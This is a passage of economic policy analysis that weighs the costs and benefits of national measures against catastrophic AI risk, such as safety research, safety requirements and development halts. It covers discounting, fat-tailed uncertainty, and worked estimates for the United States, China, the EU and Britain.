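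The value to Americans of cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points depends heavily on the size of the epidemic. If it killed 1.3 million Americans, as Covid-19 did, the safeguards would be worth about $110 billion a year at $10 million per life. If it killed only 100,000 people worldwide, and Americans died in proportion to their numbers, the safeguards would be worth about $0.3 billion a year. Most of this range arises because the experts were not asked how the deaths would be distributed. The experts also assumed that all major economies would require DNA screening, so the result is an estimate of the joint benefit, B, and the United States would get only part of it by acting alone.

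Later laboratory evidence was more reassuring. In a 2025 trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only internet access, 6.6 percent completed all three main tasks, compared with 5.2 percent of those who could also use AI models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome. The median predictions were 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, and virologists overestimated the novices most.

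The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of them answered 0.005 percent or less and another quarter answered 1 percent or more, a two-hundredfold difference. After they learned the trial's results, the median fell to 0.2 percent and the answers moved closer together. The median rose to 0.7 percent when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent succeeded without it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so governments should repeat it with current ones before relying on the lower estimate.

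### Whose lives count

The unilateral test counts only effects on a country's own residents, but US guidance on whether to count effects abroad has changed. Circular A-4 is the guidance federal agencies use to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to focus on effects on US citizens and residents, report any effects abroad separately, and use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. The 2023 version lowered the main rate to 2 percent and let agencies include effects on foreigners in their main analysis in some circumstances, partly because doing so might encourage other countries to act in return. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version.

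In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* made a similar change to the guidance on federal spending programmes, restoring a 1992 version with a standard discount rate of 7 percent. An agency would use Circular A-4 for binding safety requirements and Circular A-94 for public spending on safety.

The table applies these rules to Shulman and Thornley's example, in which the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people falls by 0.1 percentage points. The table values every life at $7 million.

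| When the catastrophe would happen | Discount rate | Americans only (billions of dollars) | Everyone (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 2% | 1,040 | 28,700 |
| In 10 years | 3% | 945 | 26,000 |
| In 10 years | 7% | 646 | 17,800 |
| In 50 years | 2% | 472 | 13,000 |
| In 50 years | 3% | 290 | 8,000 |
| In 50 years | 7% | 43 | 1,190 |

Counting everyone in the world, rather than only Americans, multiplies the benefit by more than 27 if analysts give each life the American value. If they instead valued lives in proportion to national income, as people's willingness to pay would suggest, the global benefit would be about four times the American one, because world output is roughly four times US output. Many people would find it wrong to give a life in a poor country a lower value, but the American value doesn't measure what people in poor countries would pay.

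Raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent cuts the present value of preventing a catastrophe by about 40 percent if the catastrophe is ten years away and by about 90 percent if it is 50 years away. The return to the older guidance therefore matters much less to someone who expects dangerous AI within a decade than to someone who expects it late in the century.

A catastrophe in the near future would also mainly harm people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley calculate that living Americans would get about 80 percent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. That share of the $646 billion benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the package's cost. The ozone result depended far more on the value of protecting later generations.

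Some philosophers argue that the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley do not rely on this argument when advising governments, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject. The EPA's analysis of ozone protection also counted future Americans, but they would be born whether or not the ozone layer was protected. The agency's method puts a price on illness and early death, and people who are never born because of an extinction would suffer neither.

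## Calculating when the size and probability of harm are disputed

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12 percent, and the other group put it at 20 percent. If an official thinks the sceptics are 90 percent likely to be right, the combined estimate is 2.1 percent, and about 95 percent of that comes from the view the official considers probably wrong. The EPA's analysts also worked with uncertain numbers, but most of their uncertainty was easier to manage.

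### Three kinds of uncertainty

The EPA knew that more ultraviolet light causes more melanoma, but its data gave only a range for the size of the increase. The agency could rerun the calculation with different values from that range, and further studies of patients could narrow it.

An analyst may also need to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. With no past cases to check against, the estimate rests on people's judgement. Finally, the model of the danger may be wrong. The EPA faced this problem when it left the Antarctic ozone hole out of its analysis, but the omission probably understated the danger, so it did not weaken the case for acting.

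For AI, researchers can measure parts of the problem, such as how often a safeguard fails a test. But they have no past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one, and experts disagree about whether the usual accounts of how people might lose control of AI are right. Druzin and colleagues distinguish risks scientists agree exist, risks they accept as possible but cannot put a likelihood on, and risks whose existence they dispute. They place human extinction from AI among the disputed risks. By 1988, ozone depletion was much closer to being a risk that scientists agreed existed.

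### Weitzman's argument about extreme losses

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignoring very unlikely outcomes can be a serious mistake when nobody can say how bad the worst outcome might be. In most cost-benefit calculations, an analyst can safely ignore such outcomes.

Suppose people's satisfaction is 1 − 1/C, where C is the fraction of today's consumption they have left. Losing 90 percent of consumption then lowers their satisfaction by 9 units, and losing 99 percent lowers it by 99. The table compares two sets of probabilities for such disasters. As the outcomes get worse, the probabilities fall quickly in a "thin tail" and slowly in a "fat tail".

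| Consumption left | Satisfaction lost | Probability (thin tail) | Expected loss | Probability (fat tail) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.01% | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.001% | 0.10 |

With the thin tail, the total settles at about 0.1, and leaving out the last two rows would hardly change it. With the fat tail, each further row adds another 0.1, so an analyst who stopped after four rows would report a total of 0.39, while one who continued for a hundred rows would report about 10.

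Weitzman argues that fat tails arise because we learn much less from experience about rare outcomes than about common ones. An analyst who estimates how much outcomes vary from limited data, and allows for error in that estimate, has to assign a higher probability to extreme outcomes. Weitzman proved that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of data removes the problem, and called the result the "dismal theorem". To get a usable answer, the analyst has to put a limit on the worst possible loss, and the answer then depends heavily on that limit.

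His main example was climate change. He put the chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C at about 5 percent, and the chance of more than 20°C at about 1 percent. He admitted that these figures were extremely crude. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen or so other possible disasters, but his intuition was that none was nearly as worrying as climate change.

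Weitzman thought analysts should decide case by case how much the theorem matters. Astronomers know enough about asteroid orbits and past collisions to judge a large impact very unlikely. For genetically modified crops, natural selection gives some reason to expect that engineered genes would do badly in the wild. AI has neither a long record nor an accepted argument of this kind, so by Weitzman's standard it now looks more like climate change than asteroids. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

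### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus accepted that extreme events can matter a great deal but thought the theorem rested on very strong assumptions. One is that satisfaction falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), he imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, they should pay this sum no matter how small the chance of a collision. Real societies accept very small risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive.

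The theorem also depends on a particular kind of fat tail, and a firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes it. Nordhaus used temperature records from Antarctic ice to argue that such a limit exists for warming. Nobody has found a comparable physical limit on the harm AI could do, other than the death of everyone.

Nordhaus also looked at how often economies have collapsed, using changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. The worst collapses were too rare to produce Weitzman's result unless people dislike losses more than economists usually find. This evidence is useful for wars and commodity shocks but much weaker for a worldwide catastrophe, because every country in the data had neighbours that survived and could trade with it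 or send aid.

His most useful point for AI policy is that the theorem leaves out the effect of policy. If no affordable measure can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes should not affect the choice between measures, however bad they are. A government deciding whether to act alone therefore needs to know how much its action would change the chance of those outcomes. If a rival would cause the same catastrophe a few months later, a is close to zero, so even an enormous B adds little to the case for acting alone.

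Nordhaus suggests a simple check, using the example of building near an earthquake fault. Planners might first consider only earthquakes expected once in a hundred years, and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They would then repeat the calculation with rarer and stronger earthquakes. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, the extreme cases do not matter much. If it rises to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no stable answer. An analyst studying AI can do the same by adding worse and less likely catastrophes one at a time.

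The usual way of valuing lives does put a limit on the loss. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. Avoiding a one-in-a-billion chance of this is worth $3.4 million, so tiny probabilities cannot justify unlimited spending. But the dispute then shifts to the $10 million figure, which officials derive from much smaller risks to individuals.

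### Several catastrophes at once

A government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe also has to think about pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that evaluating the policy for each threat separately can give the wrong answer if the policies are expensive.

In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. Society can prevent either one by permanently giving up 35 percent of its consumption. Considered separately, preventing each is worth 40 percent of consumption, so both policies pass a cost-benefit test. But preventing both is worth only 60 percent, because people who have already given up a large share of their consumption find it more painful to give up more. Once society has prevented one catastrophe, preventing the other is worth 33 percent of the remaining consumption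 but costs 35 percent of it, so the best choice is to prevent exactly one.

Starting with the worst danger is not always right either. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to prevent the second and third and accept the first, even though preventing the first would be best if society could prevent only one. They also applied their method, using rough figures, to seven real dangers, which did not include AI. With moderate aversion to risk, society should prevent five of the seven and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With stronger aversion, it should prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

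This problem hardly affects public spending on AI safety, which would take a tiny share of output. It could matter for a halt that cost 20 percent of a year's output, especially if the government were also making other large sacrifices. The biological safeguards would reduce the danger from both AI and bioterrorism, so an analyst should count both benefits against a single cost.

Other dangers can also change the value of preventing an AI catastrophe. Preventing a further loss is worth more if those dangers would make people poorer, as in Martin and Pindyck's example, but less if they might kill everyone, because the people saved from AI might die anyway. Jones notes that his model could include such risks by discounting the future more heavily, but he expects small ones to have little effect.

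### The value of waiting

Uncertainty can be a reason to wait if waiting provides new information. Suppose a technology has a 95 percent chance of being safe and worth $100 billion, and a 5 percent chance of doing $900 billion of irreversible harm. Adopting it now is worth $50 billion on average. Suppose also that waiting a year reduces both the benefit and the harm by 5 percent.

If the country learns for certain during the year whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth about $90 billion, because the country can reject a harmful technology. If it learns nothing, waiting is worth $47.5 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice if the chance of learning the answer is more than about 6 percent.

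Waiting is worth less if a rival goes ahead. If the rival would take half of the benefits during the year, waiting would be worth only about $45 billion, even if the country were certain to learn the truth. If the rival would adopt a harmful technology anyway, learning the truth would prevent only the harm the country itself would have caused.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same choice for a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but might turn out to have disastrous uses. Some industries that have switched could not switch back after a disaster. An industry should switch when:

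yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the chance that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that a disastrous technology's harm becomes apparent, and η is the chance that the industry could not then switch back. In the example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent, so the chance of getting trapped with a disastrous technology is 0.5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent and the yearly chance of getting trapped to about 0.2 percent, while the gain from switching has grown.

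By this formula, the least dangerous industries should switch after about 18 years, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40. If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because in their model a more capable technology also does more harm when it goes wrong. If the possible harm is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead.

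Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution about these results, and the figure of 40 years is not a forecast for AI. They model one economy with no rivals, and assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trials in a few industries, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse. Their results support temporary limits on the most dangerous uses of AI better than they support a halt to training.

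Delay also causes irreversible losses. Patients who die before a new treatment arrives cannot benefit from it, and a country that loses its lead may not regain it. Weitzman described a similar dilemma in climate policy. Letting greenhouse gases build up might prove a hugely expensive and irreversible mistake, but so might massive investment in clean energy that turns out to be partly unnecessary.

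Researchers might also learn little from a year of delay. They can test whether existing models help novices with laboratory work, and the results of one such trial brought forecasters' estimates closer together. But a halt might end with the same disagreement about whether people could control a future model, because researchers cannot test a model before it is built.

*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes a middle course in which governments build the capacity to act before the risks and benefits are unmistakable. For example, hiring expert testers and passing a law that allows a halt would cost far less than a halt itself, and would let a government act quickly if the evidence worsened.

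### Cooperation when nobody knows where the danger begins

Disputes about the danger can also make other countries less willing to join in. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in groups of ten at a German university. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15.

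When players know that the threshold is 150 chips, each has a strong reason to do their share if they expect the others to do theirs. When the threshold could be anywhere in a range, one extra chip lowers the chance of the loss only slightly. If the range is w chips wide, an extra chip saves its buyer an average of €15 / w, while an expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 return. Buying it makes sense only if w is below about 15.8. With a wider range, the players face a prisoner's dilemma.

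| Threshold (chips) | Groups that were sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed almost exactly where the theory predicted. Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an earlier experiment in which cooperation collapsed when the location of the threshold was uncertain, but not when the size of the loss was. For AI, this suggests that negotiators might gain more from agreeing on which abilities are dangerous than from agreeing on how many people a catastrophe would kill.

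In a later experiment, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether better information can restore cooperation after a bad start. They had 240 people play over ten rounds in groups of six. For some groups, the threshold could initially be anywhere between $0 and $240, and a warning halfway through narrowed that range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made the loss less likely, though not reliably, while narrowing it only to between $84 and $156 did not.

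These experiments are better evidence about incentives than about governments. Unlike students playing for a few euros, states can punish each other with tariffs, and Barrett and Dannenberg credit the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with helping to protect the ozone layer. The players also knew that a threshold existed, but whether one exists for AI is disputed. No player could do much alone, since each could buy at most 20 of the roughly 150 chips needed. The United States may be able to remove a much larger share of the danger from AI, so it could have reason to act even where the students did not.

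### Precaution and its critics

Some opponents of regulation object to counting speculative dangers at all, arguing that the benefits of AI are already visible while an AI catastrophe may never happen. Druzin and colleagues cite John McGinnis's *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) and Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) among examples of the view that rules against such dangers would slow progress and reduce AI's benefits. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said that California's vetoed safety bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction".

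Druzin and colleagues reply with the precautionary principle. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this principle now extends beyond the environment and, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate AI. Small island states made a similar argument about climate change in 1991, when the ambassador of Vanuatu said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

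The legal argument for precaution is contested. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2024 an international tribunal said that states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but extending this duty to AI would go beyond what the tribunal said.

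The critics are right that a merely imaginable danger should not automatically outweigh a real benefit. But a halt would mostly delay the benefits of future models, which are also speculative, so both sides of the calculation are uncertain forecasts.

Sunstein pointed out a different weakness of the precautionary principle in 2005. If both acting and not acting could cause serious harm, a strict version forbids both. For example, halting AI development might prevent a catastrophe, or it might give the lead to a more careless developer. The Rio version partly avoids this problem because it is limited to cost-effective measures, but a government then has to estimate costs and effects again.

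### What an analyst can still report

An analyst who cannot defend a single probability can work backwards from the cost. The break-even risk reduction is:

cost of the policy / present value of the harm if the catastrophe happened

The table shows how much a $100 billion policy would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans in order to break even. It gives this figure under two sets of assumptions and compares it with the total risk estimated by the sceptical and concerned forecasters. For simplicity, it treats the existential catastrophe in their forecasts as one that kills everyone.

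| | Harm in 10 years, discounted at 2% | Harm in 50 years, discounted at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even fall in the risk | 0.0036 percentage points | 0.087 percentage points |
| As a share of the sceptics' 0.12% | 3% | 72% |
| As a share of the concerned group's 20% | 0.02% | 0.4% |

If the harm would come within a decade, even a sceptic could support the policy, provided it removed 3 percent of the risk. If the harm is 50 years away and the government discounts at 7 percent, the sceptic should probably reject the policy, while the concerned forecaster should still accept it. The two groups can therefore agree on some policies without settling their disagreement about the probability.

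The range of results is also worth reporting, along with the assumption that changes the answer, because a government can then see which question to investigate next. The EPA's reruns never reversed its result for acting alone. Jones's result depends on the size of the risk and on how well safety spending works, and Growiec and Prettner's depends on whether satisfaction can grow without limit as people get richer.

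Break-even values can make a weak policy look good, because the required reduction in risk is often so small that almost anyone will believe a policy could achieve it. A $1 million project would need to lower the risk by only about 3 in 10 billion to break even. No test could detect such a change, so the analyst still has to explain how the project would reduce the risk.

The analyst also has to consider that a policy might increase the risk. Suppose the $100 billion policy would either lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by the same amount. If the harm is ten years away, the policy is worth its cost only if it has at least a 68 percent chance of lowering the risk. For a unilateral halt, that chance depends largely on how rivals respond.

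## Worked calculations for the United States, China and other states

A policy that costs the United States a whole year's output is worth adopting if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by 0.85 percentage points. This is output per head divided by the value of a life:

$85,000 / $10 million = 0.85%

A policy that costs 1 percent of a year's output breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth $34 trillion to Americans. These figures are for an immediate danger. If the danger is ten years away, the reduction needed to justify spending a full year's output rises from 0.85 to 1.04 percentage points at a 2 percent discount rate, and to 1.67 points at 7 percent.

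These calculations are illustrations. They combine published costs and risks with guesses about how well each policy works, so they are more useful for finding which inputs change the answer than for the answers themselves.

### The four policies in the United States

These calculations assume that each policy would remove a tenth of the risk if every state with advanced developers adopted it. Nobody has measured this fraction, and it surely differs between policies, but using the same fraction for every policy makes the effect of cost easier to see. The joint benefit, B, is then $3.4 trillion if the total risk is 1 percent, as in Jones's main example, and $408 billion if it is 0.12 percent, as the sceptical forecasters estimated.

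The table gives the net gain to Americans, a × B − K, for a high and a low value of a. For research and safety requirements, the values are 0.5 and 0.1. The high value would be about right if American and foreign developers were equally dangerous and foreigners ignored American rules and methods. For the halt, the values are 0.96, from Gan's example, and one third. The low value is one third because, if China caught up after four months, a one-year halt would delay the world's most advanced models by four months instead of twelve.

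The larger research programme costs $100 billion a year for five years. In slides from August 2025, Jones said that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of US output, was straightforward to justify.

| Policy and cost (billions of dollars) | 1% risk, high share | 1% risk, low share | 0.12% risk, high share | 0.12% risk, low share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small research programme, 11 | 1,689 | 329 | 193 | 30 |
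| Large research programme, 500 | 1,200 | −160 | −296 | −459 |
| Safety requirements, compliance only, 33 | 1,667 | 307 | 171 | 8 |
| Safety requirements with a month's delay, 151 | 1,549 | 189 | 53 | −110 |
| One-year halt, 290 | 2,974 | 843 | 102 | −154 |
| One-year halt, 1,100 | 2,164 | 33 | −708 | −964 |
| One-year halt, 6,200 | −2,936 | −5,067 | −5,808 | −6,064 |

The small research programme and the cheapest safety requirements pass the cost-benefit test in every column. The small programme's result is too favourable, however, because it assumes that $11 billion of research removes as much risk as $500 billion, which is unlikely. If the risk removed were proportional to the money spent, the small programme would fail wherever the large one does.

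A halt that costs $290 billion fails to break even only if the risk is very low and China catches up quickly. At the low share, a halt that costs $1.1 trillion doesn't come close to breaking even unless the total risk is at least about 1 percent. The most expensive halt doesn't break even in any case shown, but people who expect AI to add 20 percent to output rarely think the risk is as low as 1 percent. With a share of 0.96, this halt breaks even at a total risk of 1.9 percent. At the concerned forecasters' estimate of 20 percent, the benefits of every policy in the table exceed its costs, even with the low share.

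Delaying the catastrophe changes the results about as much as lowering its risk does. If it is 50 years away and the government discounts at 7 percent, the benefits shrink by about 97 percent. With a 1 percent risk and the high share, only the small research programme and the compliance-only requirements would still pass, out of seven policies.

The biological safeguards need a separate calculation because their main benefit is preventing epidemics. Suppose they cost $1 billion a year, which is a guess, and that adopting them everywhere would lower the yearly chance of a major epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, as the biosecurity experts' forecasts implied. If the United States alone could achieve half of that reduction, the safeguards would be worth their cost provided a typical epidemic would kill at least 24,000 Americans. If it could achieve only a tenth, the threshold would be about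 118,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed 1.3 million Americans, so the safeguards would easily be worth their cost for an epidemic of that size.

### When the halt raises the risk

The table leaves out the possibility that a halt hands the lead to more careless developers. To include it, return to the example in which American developers have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, Chinese developers have a 20 percent chance, and a year of safety work lowers the American risk by one point. If s is the chance that the halt hands China the lead, the risk falls by:

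(1 − s) × 1 point − s × 10 points

With s at 5 percent, the risk falls by 0.45 percentage points, which is worth $15.3 trillion, enough to cover the cost of even the most expensive halt. With s at 30 percent, the risk rises by 2.3 percentage points, a loss of $78 trillion before counting any costs.

| Cost of the halt (billions of dollars) | Highest chance of losing the lead at which the halt still pays |
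|---|---|
| 290 | 9.0% |
| 1,100 | 8.8% |
| 6,200 | 7.4% |

Raising the cost more than twentyfold barely changes the threshold. For someone who thinks the risks are this large, a better estimate of lost growth would therefore be much less useful than better estimates of how long China would need to catch up and how careful its developers would be.

The cost matters more when the risks are smaller. If every risk in the example were a tenth as large, the thresholds for the first two halts would be 8.3 and 6.1 percent, and the third would not be worth its cost even if the United States were certain to keep its lead.

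### What governments spend on another threat

All these results value each life at $10 million. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) questions whether governments would spend on that basis to prevent extinction, and uses asteroid defence as a test. Like an AI catastrophe, a large asteroid could kill people everywhere, and a country that deflects one also protects people who paid nothing.

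In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that NASA's programme halved the ten-year risk of an asteroid destroying all or a substantial part of the United States, from 24 in a million to 12 in a million, for about $3 billion. That is a cost of about $0.75 million per expected American life saved, far below the official value of a life.

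At $0.75 million per life, the break-even fall in risk is about 13 times as large. With a 1 percent risk and the high share, the small research programme and the compliance-only requirements would still pass the cost-benefit test, but even the $290 billion halt would fail.

This is a reason to expect governments to spend too little, but it only weakly supports using the lower value. The US government may have stopped at $3 billion because scientists had no good way to spend more, in which case the average cost per life saved is poor evidence of the most it would have paid. Chevalier also suggests that voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, and notes that the estimate would rise if the technology had diminishing returns or the mission went better than NASA expected.

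Chevalier is also concerned that a country cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction to itself, but this does not reduce the benefit to its own residents. If the United States lowers everyone's risk by 0.1 points, Americans gain the same safety whether or not foreigners gain it too. However, Chevalier also warns that other countries might cut their own safety spending or, worse, react to costly American limits on AI by taking more risk. Such a reaction would lower a.

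### Jones's result for a state acting alone

To adapt Jones's main example to a single country, multiply the removable risk by a. The best share of output to spend, s, then satisfies this equation:

e^(6.93 × s) = 4.23 × a × (1 − s)²

The number 6.93 is ten years multiplied by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because a year's output removes half of the removable risk. The number 4.23 is what the first dollar of spending brings in benefits when a is 1:

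6.93 × 0.5% removable risk × 122 years of consumption = 4.23

As spending rises, the left side of the equation grows because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The last term on the right shrinks because people who have given up more consumption place a higher value on what remains.

When a is 1, both sides equal about 3.0 at a spending share of 15.8 percent, which matches Jones. When a is one third, the first dollar brings $1.41 of benefits, and both sides equal about 1.30 at a spending share of 3.8 percent. When a is below 0.24, the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefits, so the best amount to spend is zero. The best spending share falls faster than a because a country that can remove less risk runs out of worthwhile projects sooner.

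Jones's model counts only one of the ten years of costs, and this equation has the same flaw. Counting all ten years divides 4.23 by ten. The table gives the best yearly spending under Jones's equation and under the corrected one. The last column assumes spending is ten times as effective as Jones assumed.

| Share of the removable risk the country can act on | Jones's equation | Corrected | Corrected, spending ten times as effective |
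|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.8% | 0% | 2.0% |
| One half | 8.3% | 0% | 1.1% |
| One third | 3.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| One quarter | 0.6% | 0% | 0.1% |
| One fifth | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the corrected equation and Jones's assumption about effectiveness, a country should spend nothing unless it can act on at least 1.2 percentage points of removable risk by itself. Jones's main example has 0.5 points of removable risk in total. The $100 billion that Jones called straightforward to justify would be worth spending only if it were at least 2.4 times as effective as that example assumes, or 7.1 times if the United States could act on only a third of the removable risk.

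If safety research were ten times as effective as Jones assumed, the United States should spend about $150 billion a year when it can act on a third of the risk. When it can act on half, it should spend slightly more than 1 percent of output, close to the minimum of $310 billion a year that Jones recommended in January 2026. That recommendation can therefore still hold after both corrections, but only if safety research is much more effective than assumed in the model behind it.

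### China

Chinese output per head is about $14,000, roughly a sixth of the American figure, so an analyst cannot simply use the American value of a life for China. One way to adjust it is to use studies of how the value rises with income. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* gives an income elasticity of between 0.5 and 1. Halving income halves the value if the elasticity is 1, and lowers it by about 29 percent if the elasticity is 0.5.

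These elasticities put the value of a life in China at between $1.6 million and $4.1 million. At the lower value, a Chinese policy that costs a year's output must reduce risk by 0.85 points to break even, the same as an American one, because output per person and the value of a life are both about a sixth as large in China. At the higher value, a reduction of 0.34 points is enough. If people in China would pay much less for safety, for example $0.5 million per life, the policy would need to reduce risk by 2.8 points.

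China can remove very little of the danger by halting alone. Suppose again that a joint one-year halt would lower the risk by 0.1 points. As the follower in Gan's example, China would remove at most 9 percent of that, or 0.009 points, even if it stopped permanently. The table compares this with the reduction China would need to break even if a one-year halt cost it the same share of output as it would cost the United States.

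| Cost of the halt | Fall needed at $1.6 million per life | Fall needed at $4.1 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% of a year's output | 0.008 points | 0.003 points |
| 3.7% | 0.031 points | 0.013 points |
| 20% | 0.17 points | 0.07 points |

Only the cheapest halt could pass the unilateral test, and even that is doubtful, because a year's halt would remove less danger than the permanent stop on which the 9 percent figure is based. But China might lose less than the same share of output, because after restarting it could partly catch up by copying American models. A Chinese halt might also persuade the United States to slow down, which the test leaves out.

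China gains more from joining a long halt than a short one. In Gan's example, the United States can halt alone for about a year before China overtakes it, and a halt of that length lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If China joins and both countries halt for two years, the chance falls to 7 percent, another 22 percentage points. If both halted for one year, China's participation would lower it by only two points.

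If we scale these figures down so that a joint one-year halt removes 0.1 points, joining the two-year halt removes another 0.04 points. At $1.6 million per life, China would gain by joining if each year cost it 0.9 percent of output, because it would break even at a reduction of 0.016 points. If each year cost 3.7 percent, it would need a reduction of 0.063 points to break even, so it would lose by joining. The game models also suggest that a trailing state might race if its rival raced but pause if its rival paused.

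Chevalier argues that countries may be more tempted to exploit American restraint if they value immediate economic gains more highly. This could apply to China, which is poorer than the United States. China's security assessments of chatbots show that Beijing is willing to slow its own companies, but they are weak evidence that it would do so to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

A narrower policy looks better for China. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the Chinese government could require developers to remove dangerous biological abilities before publishing them. If an epidemic killed the same fraction of people in China as Covid-19 did in the United States, it would kill about 5.4 million. At $1.6 million per life, lowering the yearly chance of such an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would be worth about $75 billion a year to China. A policy costing $1 billion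 a year would break even if China, acting alone, achieved a little over 1 percent of that reduction. The cost is again a guess, and would be higher if the requirement also made the models worse at ordinary biology.

### The European Union and Britain

According to Chevalier, output per head and estimates of the value of a life are both about half as high in Europe as in the United States. A policy costing a year's output therefore needs the same 0.85-percentage-point fall in risk to break even as in the United States. If each life is valued at $5 million, a one-percentage-point fall is worth about $22 trillion to the EU's 450 million people.

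The European Commission's highest estimate of the AI Act's cost was €500 million, or about $0.6 billion. Critics put the cost at €10 billion a year, or about $58 billion over five years. If the same rules applied everywhere would lower the risk by 0.1 points, Europe acting alone would need to achieve 0.03 percent of that reduction to cover the Commission's estimate, and 2.6 percent to cover the critics' estimate.

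How much the EU could reduce the danger of losing control of AI by acting alone depends on what American and Chinese developers would do. Few frontier developers are European, so a rule that changed only how European companies train models would remove almost none of the danger. The EU could remove more if foreign developers applied its tests to every model they train to avoid building a separate version for Europe. But they could instead release their best models late in Europe, or not at all. Europeans would then lose the products and still face the danger from abroad.

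The EU is in a stronger position against misuse within Europe, since it can apply the same rules to foreign and domestic models. These rules protect against fraud or unsafe medical software much better than against an engineered virus, which could arrive from anywhere.

Britain has about 69 million people, so at $5 million per life, the same fall in risk is worth only about a tenth as much to Britain as to the United States. Britain can justify acting alone only if the policy is cheap or unusually effective. A halt in Britain would probably achieve very little. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work to its American laboratories, so leakage would be almost complete.

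Testing looks more promising. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American and Chinese models, and a problem it finds could lead developers in either country to change their models. If Britain spent $100 million a year on such testing for five years, it would break even by lowering the risk of everyone dying by about 1.4 in a million, which is 0.14 percent of the reduction assumed for joint action. However, nobody has measured how often a failed test leads a developer to delay or change a model.

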